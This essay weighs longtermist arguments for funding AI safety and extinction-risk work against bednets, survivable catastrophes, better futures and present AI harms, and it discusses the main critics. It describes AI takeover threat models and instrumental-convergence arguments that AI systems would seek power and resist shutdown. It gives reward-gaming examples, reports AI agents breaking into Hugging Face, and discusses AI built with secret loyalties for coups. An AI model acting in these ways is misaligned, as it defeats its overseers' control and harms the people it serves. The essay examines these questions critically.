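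Thorstad cites a biosecurity study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie as an example of ignoring other dangers. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%, and assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. In one of their models, this saved a year of life for $18 to $50, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost per year of life rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If, in addition, the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

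AI safety is less exposed to this objection if AI accounts for most of the risk, because little other danger would then remain.

The population estimates assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by about 2100 and then shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if birth rates everywhere settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figure is more than 3,000 times higher. With 30 billion future people, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) for the $20 billion Open Philanthropy once estimated would be less cost-effective than buying bednets.

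If the future population is small, the gap between extinction and other disasters in future lives lost also narrows. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that a war or famine in the coming decades might reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. However, current birth rates may be a poor guide to the next thousand years, and they do not apply to digital minds. AI systems designed to multiply could fill the available space even if humans did not want to.

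*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of this but argues that it makes little difference. It supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever make extinction almost impossible, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first. Together, these make preventing a catastrophe 100 times less valuable. But if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people, a cut in extinction risk of one part in 10²⁰ would still add 10²⁶ lives in expectation.

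The reply is right that a small chance of lasting safety can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Even if the most favourable case in the table above has only a 1% chance, it contributes 0.16v, or 16 times the gain in the simple model. Uncertainty about r alone would not have this effect, because r cancels out when it never changes. The disagreement is therefore about how likely the risk is to fall almost to zero, and whether donors should act on that possibility if it is remote. One commenter on the reply points out that the argument now needs a technology that can eliminate nearly all other risks, which will not persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is possible.

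### Influence that fades

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how long the benefits of a donation can last. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would add 10,000 healthy years of life. Work on extinction risk would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To make the case for longtermism harder, he assumes that everyone on Earth working on nothing else for all that time would raise this chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

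The benefit then lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. Another catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, or another intelligent species might appear and take humanity's place. Call the yearly chance of such an event q. If people stay on Earth and enjoy 6 billion healthy years of life annually, the expected benefit in healthy years is

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ q = 0.00012 ÷ q.

This exceeds 10,000 only if q is below about one in 83 million. Tarsney considers that bound extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed it.

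His other model has people settling the stars from the year 3022, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The number of stars they can reach grows with the cube of time, so the benefit grows very fast for as long as it lasts. In this model, work on extinction risk ranks higher if q is below about one in 7,400 a year, or 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would fill each planet before moving on. If that takes a thousand years per planet, the limit falls to about 0.15% per century.

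These limits depend on the pessimistic assumption about what $1 million can do. Tarsney also tries a one-in-ten-billion effect and a solar system that holds 100 times as much value as Earth does now. Extinction work then comes out ahead even if people never reach another star, provided q is below 0.6% a year, a rate that still means a 45% chance of such an event every century.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Tarsney asks how little confidence in the favourable ones would be enough. He gives star settlement one chance in 1,000. If it happens, he gives another chance in 1,000 to events that would cancel the benefit being rarer than one in a million years. That is enough to make the work on extinction risk 47 times as good as public health. He then adds a one-in-a-million chance that each star will power computers running the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives, and the ratio rises to about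 158 billion. But the chance that the $1 million saves humanity and that all of these things then happen is

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives his challenge if donors should simply maximize expected value, but may not survive it if they should not let the tiny probabilities involved decide the matter.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Philosophers call a theory of choice fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough payoff to a guaranteed good. A fanatical donor would let a thousand children die of malaria for a one-in-10²⁶ chance of a good enough future. Many people take this as proof that expected value reasoning is flawed.

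Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. If a donor repeatedly accepts a slightly lower probability of a much larger prize, someone who rejects fanaticism has to say that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a minute drop in its probability. Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism can make a choice depend on irrelevant facts. For example, the choice between two charities might depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which neither charity can affect.

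In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020), Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with ten times as many years and 99.9% of the previous chance of getting them, then keeps repeating the offer on the same terms. Each exchange looks well worth making. But after 50,000 exchanges she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²² of receiving them, so she will almost certainly die at once.

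Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value risky options has at least one of three unwelcome implications. A reckless theory implies that a person should keep exchanging a prize for a much larger but slightly less likely one, even if she ends up with almost no chance of winning anything. A timid theory permits her to refuse a vastly larger prize because of a minute extra risk. The third kind of theory implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The paradox is therefore also a problem for people who reject fanaticism, but it does not show that recklessness is right.

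Tarsney has suggested a middle course, in which a donor must choose the gamble only if, for every possible amount of total value in the universe, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that amount as the alternative does. Because she is very uncertain how much value exists elsewhere, this rule requires her to take many reasonable gambles but often lets her refuse those with tiny chances of success. By his rough calculation, a simplified version of his $1 million example is borderline.

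The objection is much weaker if the chance of AI causing a catastrophe is several per cent. Ord estimates it at 10%, and people routinely insure their homes against much less likely events. A long future may not be improbable either. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years.

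At $100 million per basis point, a $1 million grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. That is 50 million times the chance in Tarsney's example, but the grant will still almost certainly change nothing. A funder that spends $1 billion at the same price lowers the risk by ten basis points, or one in 1,000. A small donor is easier to accuse of fanaticism than a large foundation, although both may be paying the same price for the same work.

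### Would AI seek that much power?

The figure of several per cent needs its own defence, and much of that defence rests on instrumental convergence. Having more resources and staying switched on would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all seek power, and one of them might take it from humanity permanently. Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) that the leading versions of this argument do not establish their conclusion.

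He points out that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it at any cost. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument has to show that many AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity if it is to predict a catastrophe.

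Some researchers argue for this by pointing to how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals. One program, rewarded for leaving few dry tomato plants in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, while language models understand a great deal about what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

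That is weak evidence about how a powerful system would behave, since a chatbot's description of what it would do may not match what an agent does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which few chatbots would have recommended if asked. But a break-in is far from an attempt to rule the world, so it does not fill the gap Thorstad describes.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. They studied an agent that can either enter rooms with several possible states or shut down and stay in one state forever. They showed that, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the choice with more options as favour shutting down. They suggested that capable agents would therefore tend to resist shutdown and gather resources at other agents' expense.

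Thorstad answers with an imaginary Dreamland, which has a huge number of connected states and no exit. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, which would make them easy to contain. If that seems absurd, counting states must be a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Shuffling an agent's rewards also tells us little about the goals it is likely to learn. Most ways of shuffling a kind person's preferences would produce someone who robs old ladies, but this does not mean the kind person nearly became a robber.

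These objections weaken particular arguments for expecting an AI takeover but don't show that one is impossible, and Thorstad does not offer his own probability. A reader who found them convincing might lower Ord's 10% estimate to 1% or 0.1%, which would cut the benefit of removing a given share of AI risk by a factor of ten or a hundred. That would barely affect the ranking under the largest estimates of the future's size, but it could easily reverse it under Thorstad's simple model, where AI safety is only twice as good as bednets.

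### Not knowing whether a grant helps

These calculations all assume that the money lowers the risk. Some critics argue that we may be unable to tell whether an act makes the far future better or worse, a problem known as cluelessness. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might run over either the future founder of a world government or the founder's main opponent, when nobody knows whether that government would be good.

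In that example, the driver has no more reason to expect one outcome than the other, so it seems fair to ignore both. Greaves pointed out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that other cases are harder because there are specific reasons to expect good effects, specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them.

Suppose a foundation gives a $5 million AI safety grant to a team that finds a way to make AI models follow instructions more reliably. The method makes a powerful system less likely to act against its owners' wishes. It also makes models more useful, so companies sell more of them, investors put in more money, and dangerous systems arrive sooner, when fewer safeguards are ready. If the first effect lowers existential risk by 0.03 basis points and the second raises it by between 0.01 and 0.05, the overall effect is anywhere from a cut of 0.02 basis points to an increase of the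 same size. With 10¹⁴ future people at stake, the grant's expected effect could be anywhere from 200 million lives saved to 200 million lost.

A larger future does not resolve this, because it multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. A donor who maximizes expected value can still use a best guess. If she thinks the grant lowers the risk by 0.001 basis points overall, the expected gain is 10 million lives, while the same money spent on nets would save about 1,250. But her decision would rest on a difference much smaller than the errors in her estimates. A donor who refuses to give a single best guess may be unable to say which option is better.

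Even the effect of speeding up AI is ambiguous. If aligned AI would end the time of perils, getting it ten years earlier means ten fewer years of exposure to engineered pandemics and nuclear war. But if those ten years would have given researchers time to learn how to control AI, speeding it up could be disastrous.

Many longtermists hoped that existential risk would be an exception to cluelessness, since people can identify some dangers now and have good reason to think survival is better than extinction. Thorstad doubts that this is enough, because if experts overlooked three factors that change the value of reducing risk by several orders of magnitude, they have probably overlooked others.

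Bednets have the same problem. Children who survive malaria grow up, work and have children of their own, and over centuries the effects on population and politics could be far larger than the immediate benefit. A donor can avoid these questions by counting only the effects she can foresee, but then she would no longer be using the far future to decide where to give. If she does keep using it, she has more reason to favour safety work that does little to make AI more capable, such as planning how to contain a system that has escaped its owners' control.

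## Survivable catastrophes judged by their effect on the far future

Some longtermists accept the enormous estimates of future lives but deny that preventing extinction should get most of the safety funding. They think other events could also permanently damage the far future, and that some of these are more likely than extinction or get less attention.

### When a survivable disaster matters as much

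Beckstead's "dual focus" on extinction and lesser disasters depends on a condition that is easy to write down. Let E be the chance that some danger, such as a pandemic, kills everyone. Let D be the chance that it causes a disaster people survive, and n the chance that humanity never recovers from that disaster. Survivable disasters threaten the far future at least as much as extinction does if

(D ÷ E) × n ≥ 1.

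If survivable pandemics are 100 times as likely as pandemics that kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance of never recovering from one, then

100 × 0.01 = 1,

and a longtermist should worry about both equally. If survivable pandemics are only ten times as likely, the chance of never recovering has to be 10%. If the two are equally likely, as Beckstead thought might be true of AI disasters, extinction is always the greater threat unless recovery is impossible.

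### The chance of recovery

Luisa Rodriguez (2020) examined whether the survivors of a civilizational collapse would soon die out. She considered catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's population and caused civilization to collapse. She judged extinction within about a generation exceedingly unlikely in the first case, very unlikely in the second and fairly unlikely in the third, which would leave 800,000 people alive.

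Leftover food and supplies might last some survivors between a year and a decade, which would give them time to learn to farm, and between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers already. A population can also regrow from as few as 100 to 1,000 people. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 separate groups, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is

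0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,000. This assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', which a severe nuclear winter would make less true and a hostile AI hunting for survivors would make false. Knowledge could also be harder to regain than Rodriguez expects. She mentions the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did.

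Survivors' descendants would then have to rebuild. In a companion draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez pessimistically assumed that they would lose farming as well as industry. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last glacial period, so she expected people to rediscover it. Industrialization has happened only once, and historians disagree about whether ancient Rome or Song dynasty China came close. Survivors would have fewer easily accessible fossil fuels, but they would also have books, scrap metal and machines to copy. Her best guess was that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000.

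She assumed that only a natural disaster could wipe people out in the meantime, with a chance of one in 870,000 each year. The risk over the shortest and longest of these periods is then

100 ÷ 870,000 ≈ 0.01%,

33,000 ÷ 870,000 ≈ 4%.

Rodriguez put the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%, so n, the chance of not recovering, is between 0.01% and 3%. If survivable disasters are 100 times as likely as extinction, they could be anywhere from a hundredth as important as extinction to three times as important.

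That range applies only after civilization has collapsed, and a disaster that killed a billion people might not cause a collapse. Even if half the world died, Rodriguez strongly suspected that some regions would keep their food, water and power systems running. If a disaster had a 10% chance of causing a worldwide collapse, and a collapse had a 3% chance of being permanent, n would be 0.3%. Survivable disasters would then have to be about 333 times as likely as extinction to matter as much.

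However, her calculation leaves out the weapons that survivors might find or reinvent. When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also warns against assuming that people will recover. Engineers can store data in quartz glass for a very long time, but hardly anyone has studied how to make the data understandable to people whose language and culture have changed.

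### Rebuilding a worse world

After a catastrophe, people could regain their technology and still end up with a worse future. Beckstead suggested that it might destroy the institutions behind recent social progress, or shift power from open societies to authoritarian ones. The survivors' descendants might then develop advanced AI in a more violent world, with less careful scientists. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from the research group where MacAskill works, adds that the world today may be more democratic than we should expect if history ran again.

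The recovery condition can include such losses if n is the share of the future's value that a disaster destroys on average. A disaster that always allowed recovery but left the whole future 1% worse would then count the same as one with a 1% chance of permanent collapse.

No one has good evidence about the size of this loss. The 1918 flu and the two world wars each killed about 5% of the world's population or less, and the Black Death came before the rapid progress of recent centuries. Beckstead also considered whether a catastrophe might improve the future by frightening people into preparing for worse ones, or by giving them more time to mature before they built dangerous technology. He judged that the harm would outweigh these benefits, but acknowledged that he could not formally justify this. A longtermist who shares his judgement has a reason to fund work on nuclear war and ordinary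 pandemics.

### Making good futures better

MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays make a broader challenge to the focus on extinction. MacAskill divides the value of the future into two factors. One is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. The other is how good the future will be if it does, as a share of the best future people could realistically achieve. He illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future only 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating all the risk would then add

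0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02,

or 2% of the value of the best future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

The second gain is 36 times the first.

The 10% figure is far more controversial than the 80%. MacAskill thinks a future could seem wonderful to us and still waste most of its potential, for instance if its people mistreated conscious software or made poor use of the resources in other star systems. Many people would say that a free, peaceful and happy world of 100 billion people is already close to the best possible. If the future after survival is 90% as good as it could be, eliminating the risk adds 0.18 and perfecting the future adds only 0.08, so survival is again the higher priority.

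Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds that a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future 19% as good as it could be, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future only 1% as good. If a grant does prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that it saved the badly run world. The future it saved is then worth, on average,

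0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019,

or 1.9% of the best future, a fifth of what the donor would have expected beforehand.

The same essay estimates that poor futures are a problem about 100 times as large as existential catastrophe and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times as hard to address. Taken literally, those estimates make improving the future about 100 times as valuable as protecting it, yet the essay claims only that the two have at least roughly similar priority. That caution makes sense because nobody knows whether work on improving the future can succeed. A laboratory can study AI safety by itself, but giving rights to AI systems or dividing up space would require laws and treaties. The field of AI safety took years to build, and a new field might come too late to help if AI surpasses humans within three years.

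A donor can sometimes make the future worse by reducing existential risk. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction by terrorists, but would make all later civilization 5% less valuable by limiting freedom and diversity. Bostrom's maxipok rule recommends this government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what it would be with neither the risk nor the government.

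### Why an improvement might last

Improvements matter to this argument only if they last. Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain about the long-term effects of work on values and institutions. People have been trying to change both for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, and even a good constitution is not permanent in the way extinction is.

Forethought replies that advanced AI could make a constitution as lasting as a dictatorship, because the AI systems enforcing it could compare themselves with stored copies to check that their goals had not changed. Groups that settled other star systems might also hold them indefinitely, because the distances would make attacks difficult. Forethought thinks that an arrangement of this kind is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. There are no examples of either mechanism yet, so the argument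 rests on what the technology might allow. If it is wrong, most improvements in values or laws will fade, and the longtermist case for working on them will be much weaker.

### Taking power with AI

A dictator usually needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. Forethought describes three ways this could help someone seize power. In the first two, developers make AI systems loyal to a particular leader instead of to an institution, or give them secret loyalties. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* describes the third, in which senior officials in a government or an AI project keep superhuman abilities in strategy, hacking and weapons design to themselves until they can stage a coup.

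A regime could become permanent in stages. It might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then get AI that could keep it in power forever. A 4% chance of a dictatorship that permanently halved the value of the future would be as bad, in expected value, as a 2% chance of extinction. A permanent global tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe if it destroys most of humanity's potential. A milder one might not count, so a donor who funded only work on existential risk could overlook it.

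Some ways of preventing an AI takeover make this danger worse. An AI system that always obeyed its owners would not seize power for itself, but it would help owners who wanted to. Putting all advanced AI development in a single project could end a reckless race, but it would also give the people running it enormous power. Forethought therefore prefers versions that divide power among several companies or democratic countries.

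### Futures worse than extinction

Some longtermists prioritize preventing extreme suffering over preventing extinction. They worry about "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. For example, an AI system that took over might simulate its enemies and torture them, or a civilization spread over many star systems might create vast numbers of miserable digital workers.

These risks could rank above extinction even for someone who holds the total view. If a good future has a value of 1, extinction 0, and a future full of suffering −1, then getting the suffering future instead of the good one loses twice as much as extinction would. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, which raises the loss to 5 to 11 times that of extinction. A 0.1% chance of such a future would then be as bad as a 0.5% to 1.1% chance of extinction.

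MacAskill still suspects that making good futures better is usually the higher priority. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create terrible ones, and he notes that many s-risk specialists have concluded they do not know which actions would help. His co-author Fin Moorhouse said in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the essays left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures were very unlikely.

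A donor focused on reducing suffering would have little reason to pay for bunkers to help humanity survive, but good reason to fund research on how to keep an AI system from becoming cruel if attempts to control it fail.

### From a present harm to a permanent loss

Two accounts suggest that ordinary harms from AI could build up into an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Such a collapse is existential only if people never recover from it, so the uncertainty in Rodriguez's estimates applies here too.

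*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a collapse or a hostile machine. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI does the work, companies need fewer employees, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to do what its citizens want. Companies and states that kept humans in charge might lose out to competitors that did not. Each loss of influence would make the next harder to resist, because people with less economic power would also have less say over the laws that might restore it.

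Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step in such a process needs its own evidence. Handing decisions to AI does not disempower people permanently if they can still replace the system or change the rules. The table applies this test to AI surveillance, a harm that already exists.

| Link in the chain | Support |
|---|---|
| A government uses AI to watch its critics | Governments already do this |
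| Watching them keeps the government in power for longer | Plausible, but East Germany's government fell despite a huge secret police force |
| It still holds power when AI can replace soldiers and officials | Depends on forecasts; easier to believe if that is only a few years away |
| AI then keeps it in power indefinitely | Theoretical arguments, but no example |
| It controls the world, or a large share of what people will ever use | Weak, since rival countries would have AI too |

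Even a weak chain can matter to a longtermist. Suppose surveillance raises the chance that a government survives until it has such AI by 5 percentage points. Suppose there is then a 20% chance that its rule becomes permanent, and a 10% chance that a permanent regime of this kind comes to control the world. The chance that surveillance leads to a permanent world dictatorship is

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001,

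or ten basis points. If the dictatorship halved the value of the future, the loss would equal five basis points of extinction risk. A project that made the surveillance 1% less effective would save 0.05 basis points, which is worth $5 million at $100 million per basis point. With a 1% chance of world control instead of 10%, the project would be worth $500,000. These probabilities are invented, but they show which links a donor would have to investigate before funding the project.

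Biased lending software fails this test much earlier, since no one has explained how the harm would become permanent. If any possible influence on the far future were enough, the category would include everything and wouldn't help a donor choose between grants. Greaves and Tarsney point out that even a nutritious breakfast might make someone more productive, which would slightly raise economic growth and so might affect the far future.

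### What else a longtermist should fund

If lasting dictatorship is a serious possibility, longtermists should fund more work on AI-enabled coups. Many people already work to defend democracy, but few work on this threat. Researchers could test AI systems for secret loyalties, and campaigners could press governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. Longtermists could also fund research on what values AI systems should have, since a system that escaped human control might still let people live well on Earth.

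Other work could keep decisions about digital minds and space from becoming permanent too early. Forethought suggests that new laws and treaties should expire unless people renew them. Its example is Intelsat, an international satellite project that began under interim agreements. Negotiations for a permanent settlement started after five years, and the settlement took effect four years later. Persuading officials to include an expiry clause might take little effort, but it might be impossible to change a permanent agreement once AI systems had begun to enforce it.

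The case for funding protection against survivable disasters is strongest where the work also reduces extinction risk. In their biosecurity study, Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered bringing every country's health system up to international standards, so that doctors can detect a pandemic wherever it begins. Greaves and Tarsney find the case for this convincing even if one counts only the lives saved by preventing extinction, though Thorstad's objections to the study's estimates would weaken it. A longtermist should also fund some research on recovery, because Rodriguez's range is too wide to show how much such disasters matter.

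Existing funders may leave much of the work on better futures unfunded. Forethought wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy would not want to fund many areas of this work, unlike work on AI takeover and pandemics, so money from other donors is especially valuable in those neglected areas.

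## Whether concern with extinction crowds out present harms

People who work on discrimination, surveillance and fraud by AI often object to the attention and money that extinction gets. They make four charges: that it is morally wrong to rank extinction so far above present harms, that a small group chose this ranking for everyone else, that it draws attention away from present harms, and that it draws money away from them. One charge can be true when another is false. For example, a donor could be wrong to think biased lending software matters so little, even if they never took money away from work on it. And if AI is likely to kill everyone, donors may be right to put extinction first even if fairness researchers lose grants.

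### Suffering that humanity survives

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that longtermists are shockingly dismissive of hazards that could kill huge numbers of people but leave humanity able to flourish later. Her main example is climate change, where Ord and MacAskill both ask whether warming could cause extinction or would "only" kill billions. Crary thinks it is already a moral mistake to let so much depend on that question. Climate change is killing and uprooting people now, and it falls hardest on Indigenous and other racialized groups, whom earlier injustices left vulnerable.

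Longtermists can answer that they still care about the harms they rank second, just as doctors who treat a heart attack before a broken leg still care about the leg. But the doctors get to the leg the same day, whereas on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, present harms would have to wait until the world spent far more on the long-term future than it does now.

Crary also objects to measuring harms by wellbeing alone. Suppose a coding error makes one bank refuse 1,000 applicants at random, while another bank's software refuses 1,000 Black applicants because it learned from records of past discrimination. If every applicant loses the same amount of wellbeing, adding up the losses makes the two cases equally bad. Crary thinks the second case involves an injustice that nobody can understand without knowing its history. She therefore thinks the debate over whether adding happy people improves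 the world is empty, and declines to take a side. She also rejects Peter Singer's suggestion that effective altruists should play down extinction and go back to fighting poverty, because she thinks their method would still hide the causes of poverty.

Some effective altruists reply that nothing prevents them from using qualitative evidence or funding social movements. Crary thinks their detached standpoint prevents them from doing either. Even if she is right, a hostile AI would kill the victims of discrimination along with everyone else, so people who care about injustice still need to know how likely that is. Her objection is strongest against a funder who ranks extinction above a disaster that kills billions, and much weaker against one who expects AI to kill everyone within 20 years.

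Many disputes about extinction depend more on that forecast than on ethics. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI. In 82% of the pairs the conclusions contradicted each other, mainly because the speakers made different forecasts or held different causal beliefs. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The podcast leans towards science and technology, though, so an objection like Crary's would rarely come up.

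### Where the ideas came from

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize the ideology behind the ranking. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which summarizes their paper, the ideals behind much of the drive to build human-level AI go back to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread among the people building such AI. In their view, these people make systems that harm marginalized groups, and talk about safety to avoid being held accountable for that harm.

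Gebru also blames concern about extinction for causing present harms, a more serious accusation than distracting from them. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) wrote that the movement was driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems. This has some historical basis, since people worried about dangerous AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If chatbots that repeat stereotypes reached the public sooner because of those companies, then fear of extinction made present harms worse, even if it diverted no grants from work on them.

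The origins of an idea do not settle whether it is true, so AI might still be dangerous even if longtermism had inherited its hopes for the future from eugenicists. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label "TESCREAL" explains anything. It covers people with opposite aims, such as donors who pay for AI safety and "effective accelerationists" who want to build AI as fast as possible. Torres thinks these two groups imagine almost the same future. Even if they do, a shared vision of the distant future cannot explain why one group spends its money on restraining AI and the other on speeding it up.

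### A few people choosing for everyone

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers inside the field, make the best case that the ranking is undemocratic. When they circulated the first version of their critique in 2021, Cremer was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they say that the field's most influential work combines three uncommon beliefs: transhumanism, strong longtermism and the total view applied as a theory of right action. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured any form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judges acts by their results. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 members surveyed were men.

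These beliefs affect which outcomes count as catastrophes. Under Bostrom's definition, a world where people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years, but with little new technology, is an existential catastrophe in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree, though they do not say that an unpopular view must be false. They argue that when nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let a tiny minority decide which risks humanity should take. They propose that researchers study what could cause extinction separately from how bad it would be, and that the public have a say in the policies that follow.

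A private donor can reply that philanthropy has never needed majority support. Donors funded malaria nets without a public vote, and donors who prefer other causes remain free to support them. A foundation that had to wait for broad agreement would struggle to fund anything that most people had overlooked.

This reply is weaker when the money also buys influence over laws. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp give the example of Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed in the office of US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The case shows that the funder had access to a lawmaker's office, but not that Heinrich would have chosen different priorities without the fellowship.

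Funders can also influence who criticizes them. Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that she and her co-author lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish, and over whether funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. This is one side's account, and it describes a feared loss of funding, not an actual one. But in a field with so few large donors, that fear could deter other researchers from criticizing them.

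The public agrees with the donors more about the danger of extinction from AI than about ranking it above other harms. In a 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Yet the surveys by Schubert, Coleman and their colleagues suggest that most people do not give extinction the special priority that longtermists do. A citizens' assembly might well vote to spend money on AI safety, but would probably not rank it far above everything else.

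### How a distraction might work

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued in 2023 that calling hypothetical existential harms more important shifts resources and legislators' attention away from existing harms. Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch say this could happen through expected value calculations, in which no violation of a living person's rights can outweigh so many future lives. They say these calculations prevent work on present harms and work on long-term safety from supporting each other, as they otherwise could, and favour dangers that are easy to model, such as a misaligned AI. They think it comparably plausible that human rights abuses could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against an existential threat.

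They also say that belief in coming superintelligence leads government officials to discuss how to align a system they assume is inevitable, instead of deciding which AI systems to allow and who should build them. AlgorithmWatch prefers to study what AI does now. It develops methods for assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights, and it has tested whether chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation work for regional candidates in Germany.

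The expected-value argument applies to strong longtermists, but Open Philanthropy designed its worldview buckets so that such calculations could not take up the whole budget. A donor who counts only people alive today would also get less extreme results. Many people who warn about extinction also want less AI, which makes it harder to accuse them of treating the technology as inevitable.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into a sequence of causal steps and test each one. The argument, as they set it out, is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. They answer that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the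 investment, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing down dangers rather than emphasising them. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

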